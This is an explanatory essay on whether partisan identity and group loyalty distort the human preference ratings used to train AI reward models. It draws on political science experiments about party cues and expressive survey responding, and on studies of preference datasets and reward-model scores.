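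Feelings about the party may matter too. In *Physiological Responses and Partisan Bias* (2015), Petersen, Giessing and Nielsen showed 58 people at a Danish university the logos of two parties while measuring their skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. The participants then judged 16 policy proposals with randomly assigned logos. Supporters of a party agreed more with its proposals only if their bodies had reacted strongly to its logo. For the strongest reactions, the difference in agreement between supporters and others was 30% to 40% of the scale.

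If supporters used logos only as information, their agreement should not depend on how excited the logo made them. But skin conductance measures how strong a feeling is, not whether it is pleasant. The sample is also small, and people who react strongly to a party logo may differ in other ways, such as knowing more about what the party stands for. Party-cue experiments in general have the same problem, because researchers can randomly assign labels but not party membership. Democrats and Republicans may react differently to the same label for reasons other than their party membership.

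### When party and policy predict the same vote

Outside experiments, the two explanations are even harder to separate. A Republican who opposes immigration and votes for a Republican candidate might be acting out of party loyalty or choosing the candidate whose policies are closer to their own. Anthony Fowler argued in 2020 that much of the evidence for blind party loyalty has this problem. Party membership predicts votes extremely well, but it would also do so if people voted on policy, because people tend to belong to the party they agree with.

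The political scientist Steven Rogers accepted part of this argument but replied that party also works indirectly, by shaping the policy views that people then vote on. The difference is easiest to see in a simplified model. Let g be a person's party (+1 or −1) and x their policy position, and suppose that

x = b × g + other influences,
support for a candidate = c × x + d × g.

The direct effect of party is d, which remains when we compare people with the same policy views. The total effect is d + b × c. If b = 0.6, c = 1 and d = 0.2, the total is 0.8, and three quarters of it passes through policy views. A researcher who controls for policy views would report 0.2 and might conclude that party hardly matters.

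Rogers also reanalyzed the shift of white Southerners to the Republicans and an experiment with hypothetical candidates. After accounting for politicians' own decisions and the complexity of real political information, Rogers found that voters responded less to policy than Fowler had estimated. Fowler replied with *Defending Sober Voters against Sensationalist Scholars* (2020), which discusses the distinction between direct and indirect effects. Both scholars accept that a person can vote on both policy and party loyalty.

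Much of this dispute is about which effect to call party influence. The distinction matters for a reward model because only the direct effect makes someone prefer an answer for a reason other than its content. The indirect effect changes what people want an answer to recommend, as when Maria sincerely adopts her party's view on immigration. *Policy basis of group sentiments* cites evidence that influence can also run the other way, with views on culture-war issues changing which party people identify with. In that case, b × g would count opinions people already held as the party's influence.

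*Is affective polarization driven by identity, loyalty, or substance?* (Orr, Fowler and Huber, 2023) applies the same criticism to dislike between partisans. It shows that even if people cared only about policy agreement, we would expect the earlier finding that they like members of their own party better. People infer a stranger's policy views from the stranger's party, and the party from the policy views. When the researchers made party and policy conflict, partisans cared much more about agreement on policy.

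This offers another interpretation of Mason's finding that hostility between parties grows with sorting even when issue positions stay constant. People can infer from a party label whether someone agrees with them on many issues beyond the six in Mason's measure. Orr and colleagues conclude that there is little convincing evidence that people care about party for its own sake, but their experiments concern how people feel about other people. A Democrat might happily befriend a Republican who shares their views and still follow the Democratic leadership on a bill they know little about. Agreement on policy can explain Cohen's reversals and the shifts toward Trump's liberal positions only if people learned something about the policy from its sponsor.

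### Human and AI labels on the same passage

Other experiments use the same method with labels that name a human or an AI as the author. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote its own version of each passage. Each of 556 people compared five pairs and chose the passage that better matched a given style, such as science fiction or Cockney. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

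| Share choosing the AI-written passage | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' choices by 34.3. Let c be the AI passage's average lead in content and h the bonus for a human label, both in the units of the Bradley–Terry model. The gap between the passages is then c − h with correct labels and c + h with swapped ones. For people, c is about 0.19 and h about 0.28. From these values we would expect people to choose the AI passage 54.7% of the time without labels, close to the actual 55.3%. As in the experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, the effects of label and content seem to be roughly additive. For the AI judges, h is about 0.72.

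The human label named Queneau, a famous writer, so the labels differed in fame as well as authorship. Haverals and Martin got a similar effect with the neutral labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they tested those only on AI judges. Some of the 13.7-point effect among human judges may therefore come from respect for Queneau.

People relied less on the label when they could check the text against a clear rule. One style, the lipogram, forbids the letter "e". Queneau's translator obeyed the rule, while GPT-4 broke it nine times. When the labels were correct, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, and 6 of 33 chose it when it was labeled as human. Among the AI judges, the human label raised the share choosing it from 29% to 64%. These are small numbers for a single style, but they fit the idea that people use labels most when the content is harder to judge.

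The reasons the AI judges gave for their choices also changed with the labels. They praised the heavy phonetic spelling of the human Cockney passage when it was correctly labeled, but one called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labeled as AI-written. In a larger test with 14 models, swapping the labels reversed the judge's choice in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons.

These results don't show political loyalty. A human reader could favor humans as their own group, but the AI judges favored humans without belonging to that group. Haverals and Martin suspect that the models learned this bias from human writing and from human feedback during training. A strong label effect can evidently arise from learned associations, even when the judge doesn't belong to the favored group. The task also asked which passage fit a style, not which one people liked, so a reader might reasonably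 treat a famous author's name as evidence about quality.

AI judges sometimes react to labels less than people do. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of online comments on a five-point scale. Comments containing a fallacy averaged 2.40 without a label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label. Comments without a fallacy got similar ratings under every label. Three AI models gave largely the same ratings whatever the label.

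The tasks may explain the difference. Nahar and colleagues had judges rate one comment at a time for logic, whereas Haverals and Martin had them choose between two labeled passages by style. The models also differed, and AI companies have since released newer ones, so we can't infer from either result how strongly today's AI judges react to labels. Checkable content doesn't always protect people from a label's influence either, since the human label helped only the comments with faulty reasoning. Readers can easily check whether a letter is missing, but they may not give an argument enough thought to notice that it is bad.

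### A chatbot that seems to favor the other party

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment that combines authorship and party politics. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that each job an immigrant takes means one fewer for citizens. ChatGPT had three turns to persuade them of the view most economists hold, and was told to stay truthful.

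Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his donation to Trump's inauguration and saw him with Trump. Another group read that AI systems can be biased, with no party named, and a control group read nothing.

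In the control group, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The general warning made almost no difference, so the effect came from the partisan direction of the bias rather than from doubts about AI in general. In the control group, 34.4% of people gave up the misconception entirely, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning.

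In the transcripts, people who had read the stronger warning wrote and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison see this as a sign that partisans were defending their side. But if loyalty were the cause, we would expect the warning to have a bigger effect on strong partisans and on people who most distrusted the other party, and it did not clearly do so. Someone with no party loyalty could also argue harder with a source they had just learned was slanted. ChatGPT kept 72% of its persuasive effect after the stronger warning, so people still responded largely to what it said.

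Participants never saw an alternative answer, so their changes of opinion don't show a preference between two answers. They did rate how persuasive ChatGPT had been, which is closer to a rater's job, and those who had read the stronger warning rated it 0.31 standard deviations lower. But an ordinary rater compares two answers from the same system, so distrust of ChatGPT doesn't affect the choice if it lowers the value of both answers equally. A group cue can change the choice only if it affects the two answers differently, as it might if one said "undocumented" and the other "illegal". None of these experiments attached a party label to just one of two AI answers and asked people which they preferred.

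## Do people mean the partisan answers they give?

When a party label changes someone's answer, they may have changed their mind or may only be showing support for their side. A rater like Tom, who wants less immigration but picks answer A to avoid betraying his friends, misstates his own view.

Political scientists call this kind of insincerity expressive responding. In Malka and Adelman's definition (*Expressive Survey Responding*), the person both wants to support a political side and misreports what they privately think. The definition excludes someone who sincerely holds a view because it fits their identity.

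Most tests use questions of fact, because researchers can check the answers. Unemployment fell from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan, but in a 1988 survey only about 30% of strong Democrats said it had improved since 1980, compared with over 80% of strong Republicans. The other Democrats may not have known, or may have known but not wanted to credit a Republican president.

### Paying people to be right

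To separate these explanations, researchers pay some respondents, but not others, for correct answers. Payment gives people no new information about the economy, so if it narrows the gap between the parties, some of the unpaid answers must have been more partisan than what people knew or could have worked out.

Prior, Sood and Khanna ran this test in national surveys in 2004 and 2008 (*You Cannot be Serious*, 2015). Respondents answered five questions on subjects such as unemployment, the federal debt and the price of gas. Some earned $1 or $2 for each correct answer, and time limits made it harder to look the answers up. The researchers sorted wrong answers by whether they made the respondent's party look better or worse. Because George W. Bush was president, an unemployment figure that was too low favored Republicans, for example, and one that was too high favored Democrats. They measured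 bias as the share of favorable errors minus the share of unfavorable ones.

| Answers by partisans, both surveys | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that flattered their party | 39.6% | 34.8% |
| Correct | 32.3% | 36.5% |
| Errors that did not flatter their party | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Bias, in percentage points | 11.5 | 6.1 |

Payment reduced the bias by 5.4 points, or almost half, but the standard error is 2.6, so the true reduction could be close to zero or around 10 points. In 2008, another group got no money but read that it was important to answer as accurately as they could. Their bias was 3.4 points, about the same as the paid group's 3.8 and well below the 9.9 of the group that got neither money nor the message. Payment and the message each had roughly half as much effect when the questions mentioned President Bush, but that difference could be due to chance.

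A simple calculation shows whose answers payment should change. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a person believes with probability q that the one unflattering to their party is correct. Giving that answer instead of the flattering one raises their expected payment by

(2q − 1) × m,

where m is the payment for a correct answer. They will give the unflattering answer if this is more than the pleasure of cheering is worth to them. With a payment of $2, someone who is 90% sure gains $1.60, while someone who is 55% sure gains only 20 cents. If cheering is worth 50 cents to both, payment changes only the first person's answer.

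The surveys fit this prediction. Payment and the appeal for accuracy made no difference to people who knew little about politics, but reduced bias among those who knew more. Without these incentives, better-informed partisans were more biased than less-informed ones, much as Achen and Bartels had found with the budget deficit. The incentives removed that pattern, which suggests that some well-informed partisans knew more than their answers showed.

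Payment can also change an answer that was hasty and biased but sincere. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate might reason that a Republican is president, so it must be high. With money at stake, the same person might also remember that their sister found work easily. Prior and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which matches Zaller and Feldman's idea that people answer from whatever considerations come to mind.

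Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran similar experiments but measured the gap between the average Democrat's and Republican's answers. Malka and Adelman report that in the first experiment, the chance to win a $200 gift certificate reduced this gap from 11.8% of the scale to 5.3%. An appeal for accuracy had no clear effect, unlike in the 2008 survey. In the second experiment, the gap was 14.5% without payment, 5.8% when people were paid for correct answers, and 2.8% when they were also paid for answering "don't know".

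The final drop in the gap shows mainly that many partisans were unsure of their answers, not that people agree almost completely once they have a reason to be honest. Close to half of the responses in the last condition were "don't know", and the researchers placed these at the middle of the scale. If half of each party moves to the middle and the rest keep a gap of 5.8%, the overall gap falls to 2.9%. When partisans had no way to say they were unsure, they may have sincerely guessed in their party's favor.

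### What else the money might change

Critics of these experiments point out that a paid respondent wants to give the answer the researcher will count as correct. Someone who believes the government falsifies its unemployment figures could still earn $2 by repeating the official number. The partisan gap would then shrink because payment made people less sincere.

Asking about the future largely avoids this problem, because the researcher doesn't know the answer either. In PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, the political scientist Matthew Graham describes paying people for correct predictions about the economy. They couldn't look up the answers, so they had to rely on their general impressions. The experiment found no evidence that respondents were exaggerating their economic views for partisan reasons.

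Farjam and Bravo (2024), in *Do you really believe that?*, compared each person's answer to an ordinary opinion question with an estimate they were paid to get right. They recruited 902 Americans through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to one of two topics. Those assigned global warming first said how much they agreed that American temperatures had "increased drastically" over the past century, then estimated how much the average temperature in a randomly chosen state had changed between the 1950s and the 2010s. A perfect estimate earned a $2 bonus, which shrank to zero at an error of 2°F.

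The other topic was whether areas of the United States with a larger Black population have higher crime rates. The statement was only about the statistical pattern, not its cause. For the paid task, people estimated the ratio between the homicide death rates of two unnamed states, one with the third-highest share of Black residents and one with the third-lowest.

| Republicans' average minus Democrats', in standard deviations | Unpaid agreement | Paid estimate |
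|---|---|---|
| Global warming | −0.30 | 0.08 |
| Race and crime | 0.37 | 0.29 |

These figures come from the study's regression, which adjusts for age, gender, income and education. The parties disagreed about warming in the opinion question, but their paid estimates did not clearly differ. On race and crime, most of the disagreement remained when money was at stake. In the unpaid answers, about 15% of Republicans on warming and 30% of Democrats on race and crime strongly rejected the statement. No such extreme groups appeared in the paid estimates.

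Farjam and Bravo suggest that some Republicans publicly deny global warming while privately accepting it. But two people could both estimate a rise of 2°F and still disagree about whether it is drastic. The question format changed along with the payment, so the study can't isolate the effect of payment. The average error on warming was also about 3°F for both parties, too large to earn any bonus. People guessing that widely may show no partisan gap simply because they don't know the answer.

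### Where the partisan gap survives

Malka and Adelman object that the early experiments mostly asked about matters few partisans care about. They describe later experiments by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar on heavily disputed claims, such as whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Without payment, the partisan gaps were mostly 30 to 50 percentage points, and payment reduced them by about a third. On COVID-19, where the largest gap was 50 points, paying either 25 cents or $1 per correct answer did not reduce the disagreement.

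The COVID-19 result is good evidence that people meant their answers. The other result is less clear. Payment removed a third of a 40-point gap, or about 13 points, which is a smaller proportion of the gap but more points than it removed in either of the main experiments by Bullock and colleagues.

People's behavior supports the COVID-19 result. Malka and Adelman cite a study from April 2020 in which paying people for accurate predictions of case numbers did not bring the two parties' predictions closer together. Phone location data also showed less social distancing in Republican-voting counties, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between counties. This suggests that the parties disagreed about the danger and weren't just giving interviewers different answers.

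Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, looked for insincerity without relying only on payment. He tried several ways of discouraging expressive answers about political rumors. Malka and Adelman report that none of them changed how many Republicans said Barack Obama was a Muslim, or how many Democrats said the federal government was involved in the September 11 attacks.

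*Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024) used eight methods to test whether people who endorsed Donald Trump's false claim that fraud decided the 2020 election believed it. The methods included appeals for honesty, bets on related future events, and a list on which people reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody could identify their answer to any one statement. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it, but only about half were confident, while the rest just found it plausible. *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, from Northwestern's CCPP, reports a similar conclusion from a study that surveyed people eight times during and after the 2020 election.

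These results may not apply to other topics. In *Trump's Big Lie*, Graham calls the fraud claim a rare exception and argues that polls usually exaggerate how many people believe misinformation. Some respondents want to make a partisan point, while others pick whatever sounds plausible.

Some respondents do misreport what they believe. In another experiment that Malka and Adelman describe, respondents saw photographs of the crowds at Obama's 2009 inauguration and Trump's in 2017, labeled only A and B, and said which crowd was larger. The answer was obvious, yet 15% of Trump voters chose the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Honest mistakes can't easily explain that difference. But 85% of Trump voters did not give the answer that favored their side.

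Even when paying people makes their answers more honest, those answers may predict their behavior less well. In the experiments by Bullock and colleagues, the beliefs people stated without payment predicted their votes better than the beliefs they stated when paid. Malka and Adelman describe partisans who accepted bad news about the economy under their own president and then decided that presidents have little influence over the economy. They argue that partisans often use facts to justify a loyalty they already have, so giving up one fact doesn't weaken that loyalty.

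Raters mostly report preferences, and none of these experiments paid people to report a preference honestly. A developer can't pay someone for correctly preferring answer A on immigration, because there is no answer key. Bullock and colleagues speculated that people might misstate their political attitudes for the same reasons they misstate facts. Malka and Adelman found no convincing evidence that people do this.

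### When one vote decides less

The theory of expressive voting predicts that people will cheer for their party more when their own choice is less likely to affect the outcome. Malka and Adelman describe a test of this that Andrea Robbett and Peter Hans Matthews published in 2018. Participants could earn money by answering political questions correctly. Some were paid if their own answer was correct, while others voted in a group and were paid only if a majority was correct.

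Suppose you vote in a group of five, and each of the other four is equally likely to be right or wrong. Your vote matters only if they split two against two, which happens with probability 6/16, or 37.5%. If you know the correct answer and it pays $1, giving it is worth $1 when you decide alone but only 37.5 cents in the group. If cheering for your party is worth 50 cents to you, you answer correctly when alone but vote for your party's answer in the group.

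As predicted, the gap between the parties was wider when people voted (about 13 percentage points) than when they decided alone (about 5 points). Voters were also 12 points less likely to give a correct answer that was unflattering to their party. This is better evidence for expressive voting than Caplan's appeal to introspection, because the experiment changed how much each person's answer mattered.

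But someone whose vote counts for less also has less reason to think hard. They might sincerely guess in their party's favor without trying to remember anything more accurate. Both explanations predict that raters will give more partisan answers than voters in a group of five, since a single click influences a trained system far less than one vote influences the group. The explanations differ in whether the rater knows a better answer and withholds it.

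### Who wants to remove false headlines

*Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) is the closest study to the rating of AI answers. Its participants, 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans, said whether a social media company should remove false political headlines. Raters similarly apply a standard to a piece of text when they decide whether an AI system's answer is acceptable.

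Democrats and Republicans could disagree about removing headlines for three reasons. They might disagree about which headlines are false. They might want to keep falsehoods that help their own party, which the researchers call party promotion. Or they might have different standards for when a company should remove headlines they agree are false.

To reduce disagreement about facts, the researchers told participants that independent fact-checkers had established that each headline was false. Each participant then judged one headline that favored their own party and one that favored the other. One pro-Republican headline falsely reported that Joe Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it.

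If party promotion were the only cause, Democrats would be more willing than Republicans to remove pro-Republican headlines and less willing to remove pro-Democratic ones. If the parties differed only in their standards for removal, the gap between them would be the same for both kinds of headline.

| Probability of favoring removal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline favors Democrats | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
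| Headline favors Republicans | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Overall, Democrats favored removal with probability 0.69 and Republicans with probability 0.34. For Democrats, the probability was 0.11 lower when a headline helped their own party, while Republicans treated both kinds alike. The average gap between the parties in the table is about 0.36, and it rises or falls by only about 0.06 depending on which party a headline helps, so most of the disagreement had another source.

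Despite the fact-checkers' verdict, participants still rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate, and people in both parties believed headlines that favored their own side more often. Democrats thought that 25% of pro-Democratic headlines and 11% of pro-Republican ones were accurate. For Republicans, the figures were 21% and 32%.

These beliefs can't explain why Democrats favored removal 35 percentage points more often than Republicans. Averaged over both kinds of headline, Democrats rated 82% as inaccurate and Republicans 73.5%. If everyone had wanted to remove exactly the headlines they thought were false, the gap would have been only 8.5 points. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to favor removal when Appel and colleagues looked only at people who rated a headline as inaccurate, and also when they looked only at eight headlines that both parties largely agreed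 were false.

Beliefs explain more of the favoritism among Democrats. Appel and colleagues estimate that about 62% of it came from Democrats thinking their own side's headlines were more accurate. The remaining effect was 0.04, a small fraction of the difference in standards. The 62% estimate is less secure than the main comparison, because the researchers could randomly assign headlines but not beliefs about them. Trust in fact-checkers, for example, might affect both whether people believe a headline and whether they want it removed.

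Republicans were also more likely to call removal censorship, with probability 0.65 compared with 0.29 for Democrats, and neither party's answer depended on which side the headline favored. Democrats were again less likely, by 0.13, to say they would report a headline as harmful when it favored their own side, but Republicans were not.

These results count against the idea that people answer simply to cheer for their party, especially among Republicans. Republicans could have asked the company to delete falsehoods about their own politicians and keep those about Democrats. Instead, they applied one standard to both parties' headlines, which is much more consistent with having a settled position on content moderation.

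Even so, people could express a consistent standard to show support for a party. A Republican might say that companies should leave everything online because that is what Republicans say. The survey did not pay people or observe their behavior on a real platform. It also covered only political headlines, mostly attacks on the other party's politicians, so people might be less even-handed about other material.

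A general rule can also serve a party's interests. Appel and colleagues note that misinformation favoring Republicans is more common on social media, and that Republicans may oppose removing misinformation because they think companies target their side. Someone with that motive would apply the same rule to both headlines in the experiment, so the experiment can't detect a preference for rules that help one's party overall, though it can detect favoritism toward a particular headline.

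Party leaders may have supplied the standards too. Republican politicians have recently described the removal of online content as censorship, while Democratic politicians have generally supported moderation. Appel and colleagues cite a study from about 15 years earlier in which Democrats favored protecting free speech more than Republicans did. People who learned their standards from party leaders may still hold them sincerely, as Maria does on immigration, until those leaders change their position.

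## How much group disagreement reaches feedback on AI answers?

Appel and colleagues showed people only political headlines, but most of what people ask a chatbot is not political. Group disagreement can affect a reward model only if raters compare answers to questions that divide groups and the two answers differ on the point in dispute.

### What raters compare

Raters' tasks fall roughly into four kinds. Some involve answers that can be checked, such as a sum or a piece of code, and Democrats and Republicans should agree on which is right. Others involve answers that differ mainly in style and helpfulness, where tastes may vary with age or education but have no obvious link to party. Judgments of harm, such as whether the system should have refused a request, are closer to the headline experiment, in which the parties applied different standards. Only comparisons on contested political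 questions, like the one about immigration, closely resemble what political scientists study.

Published counts of preference data use other categories, but they suggest that the political share can be very small. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used AI classifiers to search the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. The classifiers labeled 1.9% of the texts in its preference data as left-leaning and 0.4% as right-leaning, compared with 3.8% and 2.2% in its pretraining data, the general text from which a model first learns language. These numbers are rough, because the classifiers make mistakes and count centrist political texts as neutral.

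Because so few of the texts are political, strong disagreement about them can have little effect on an average over all comparisons. If 2.3% of comparisons were political, and knowing a rater's party improved predictions on those by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy would rise by less than half a percentage point.

How much group disagreement reaches feedback depends heavily on what designers ask raters to discuss. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares exchanges that contain a claim across several collections. Factual matters dominated those in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Meta's Community Alignment had relatively more about morality, relationships and how users see themselves. Its designers had encouraged this by telling raters who wrote their own prompts to discuss something that was important to them or represented their values,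 according to *PLURAL* (2026). The counts below come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who built Community Alignment.

| Data set | Raters | Comparisons | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | Mostly factual |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | One third free choice, one third personal values, one third controversy |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | More moral and personal questions |

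The comparisons in HH-RLHF come from 115 raters, who made almost 1,500 each on average. A reward model trained on them learns from those raters' preferences, whatever groups they belong to.

### Age, ethnicity and party in HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) measured how preferences differ between groups in ordinary chats with AI. The project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a company that supplies research participants. Each person chose a topic and sent every message to two anonymous AI systems at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked the better system or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities. The researchers compared 28 systems and recruited people in 22 groups, defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

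A young Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of these groups, so the researchers needed a way to tell which one accounted for a preference. They extended the Bradley–Terry model with ties and group terms. Let θ be a system's overall strength, and let u be the sum of the adjustments for a rater's age, ethnic and political groups. System A's advantage over system B is then

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3,

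and the probabilities of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are in the proportions e^η : ν : e^(−η), where ν sets how common ties are. Suppose A leads by 0.2 overall and ν is 0.22. A rater with no group adjustments picks A 54% of the time and B 36%, and calls a tie otherwise. If another rater's adjustments favor B by 0.35, A's advantage disappears and each system wins 45% of the time.

Age changed the ranking most. A system's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

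These shifts may exaggerate the disagreement. Many of the lower-ranked systems were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight difference in taste could move a system several places in the rankings. Participants also chose their own topics, so older people may have asked about things that a different system handles better.

The small figure for politics is hard to apply to political questions. Health, sports, technology, cooking and the creative arts made up 45% of the conversations, and no other subject exceeded 7.5%. The formula also gives each political group a single adjustment per assistant, whatever the topic, so a sharp split over immigration would mostly be averaged away by conversations about other subjects. HUMAINE is good evidence that party has little influence on which assistant people like in general, but it doesn't show how party affects a choice between two answers about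 immigration.

Ordinary chats also reveal little about how people judge harm. Participants called a tie 65% of the time when they compared the systems on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when they compared them overall. Petrova and colleagues suggest that either the systems have become equally safe or safety rarely comes up in open-ended conversations.

### Disagreement between and within groups

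Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought out controversial topics for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which they collected in late 2023 using 21 AI systems that are now old. They asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something people in their community or country disagree on. Up to four systems answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good, whereas the summary project on which PAL found almost no sign of different ideal points did.

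Rankings of AI models differed between regions. An early Llama model placed seven positions lower among participants in Asia than overall, and an early Mistral model placed seven positions higher in Africa. But rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 participants, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting the highest rating when it appeared alongside others. The lack of a majority favorite could reflect individual taste as easily as group membership.

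People from different groups might also rate systems differently because they ask different things. To address this, Kirk and colleagues looked for nearly identical prompts, such as the question of whether God exists, which seven religious and seven nonreligious participants had asked. People still gave different ratings when they asked the same question, although part of that difference must come from the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found within individual raters. PRISM recorded religion, ethnicity, age and other traits, but its standard background questions did not cover political party.

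*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compares groups more directly. It uses an AI system to write principles that reproduce a set of choices, and principles written for one group of PRISM raters predicted another group's choices poorly. This is weak evidence of a group difference because the researchers used only 30 comparisons from the first group, all of which Mistral-7B had won, and 80 from the second, all of which Llama-2-7B had lost. The two sets of principles may therefore differ because of the AI systems rather than the raters.

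PRISM's deeper limitation is that its answers may have been too similar for raters to disagree about. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to differ in values, for example by stressing religious tradition or secular reason. In every country, some people leaned toward each side. When 21 AI systems answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular reason and individual self-expression. When a system wrote a set of four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included at least one traditional answer.

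Raters who prefer the answer closer to their own views are indifferent between answers with the same position. Two raters can therefore disagree strongly about religion without showing it in their choices, if the answers they compare don't differ on religion.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing PRISM's raters with an AI judge that judged every answer by one value, such as tradition. Training an AI system on the judge's choices among PRISM's answers barely changed the system's behavior. The researchers then told a model to write four new answers together that represented diverse values. After fine-tuning on the same judge's choices among these, the system beat its original version on the chosen value in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. So even a rater with one overriding value can fail to influence the system if the answers never differ on that value.

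This could explain why Eldagla and colleagues found no personal preferences in PRISM. It explains their result in Community Alignment less well, because Zhang and colleagues used the new technique to make the answers there more diverse.

The spread of values in the 15,000-person survey is also weaker evidence of lasting differences than it looks. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged a person's scores on each of two value dimensions. If the prompts were evenly divided between the dimensions, each participant saw about seven per dimension. Someone choosing at random among the three answers would average below 0.3 or above 0.7 a quarter of the time. So even if nobody in a country had settled values, some people would still score near each end.

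Ordinary surveys show roughly how much people differ within political groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that in the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. Suppose we split the public in half by political views and pick one person from each half. If attitudes follow a bell curve in both halves, we could use the pair's politics to guess correctly who has more traditional views on gender 68% of the time, and who has more confidence in banks 57% of the time. Knowing a rater's politics would help a little in predicting their attitudes, and much less on some topics than on others.

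AI systems that imitate survey respondents exaggerate these differences. In their answers, political views appeared to explain 60% to 69% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles. A developer who replaced human raters with such imitations would see far more disagreement between groups than exists among people.

### A slant that both parties see

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 questions on contested political subjects, such as the death penalty and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Americans then judged the slant of the answers. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments, comparing answers side by side without knowing which model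 had written them.

Members of both parties perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and on 18 of the 30 questions they perceived almost every model's answers that way. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and they saw one in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in those of seven. The results describe models from early 2025, which the companies have since replaced.

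This agreement counts against one version of the identity account, in which party loyalty distorts what people see. If the distortion were strong, Democrats should have seen answers that favored their side as neutral. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, which fits a mild distortion, but an answer may also seem further left to someone whose own views are further right.

The rest of the identity account could still be right, because people can favor the answer that sounds like their side only if they can tell which one it is. The spatial account also requires people to agree on which side an answer sounds like. Sabin-Miller and colleagues found this agreement for political statements too, but it can't be used to choose between the accounts because both require it.

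People can agree about which way an answer slants and still prefer different answers. Maria and Tom would both say that answer A on immigration is further left than B, yet she usually picks A and he usually picks B. A reward model learns from their choices, not from their shared judgment of the slant. People can also recognize that an answer favors their side without wanting it to. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them. Harrison quotes one neutral answer on the death penalty that gave strong arguments from both sides. A person might prefer it because it is closer to the center or because it is more informative, and this comparison can't separate the two reasons.

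### Opinions and group names in trained reward models

Group preferences that reach the feedback might show up in the scores of trained reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gave seven open reward models questions from American opinion surveys, pairing each question with every possible answer. The scores could then be turned into percentages and compared with the answers of 60 social groups.

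Suppose a reward model assigns scores of 2, 1 and 0 to three answers on a scale, and these scores become 67%, 24% and 9%. If a group splits 40%, 40% and 20% across the same answers, the match is 0.81 on Elle's measure, where 1 is perfect.

How well the scores matched people's opinions depended mostly on the reward model. For PRISM's participants as a whole, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across the seven models. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 across all groups and 0.83 across political parties. The scores came closest to the opinions of people in the American South with less formal education.

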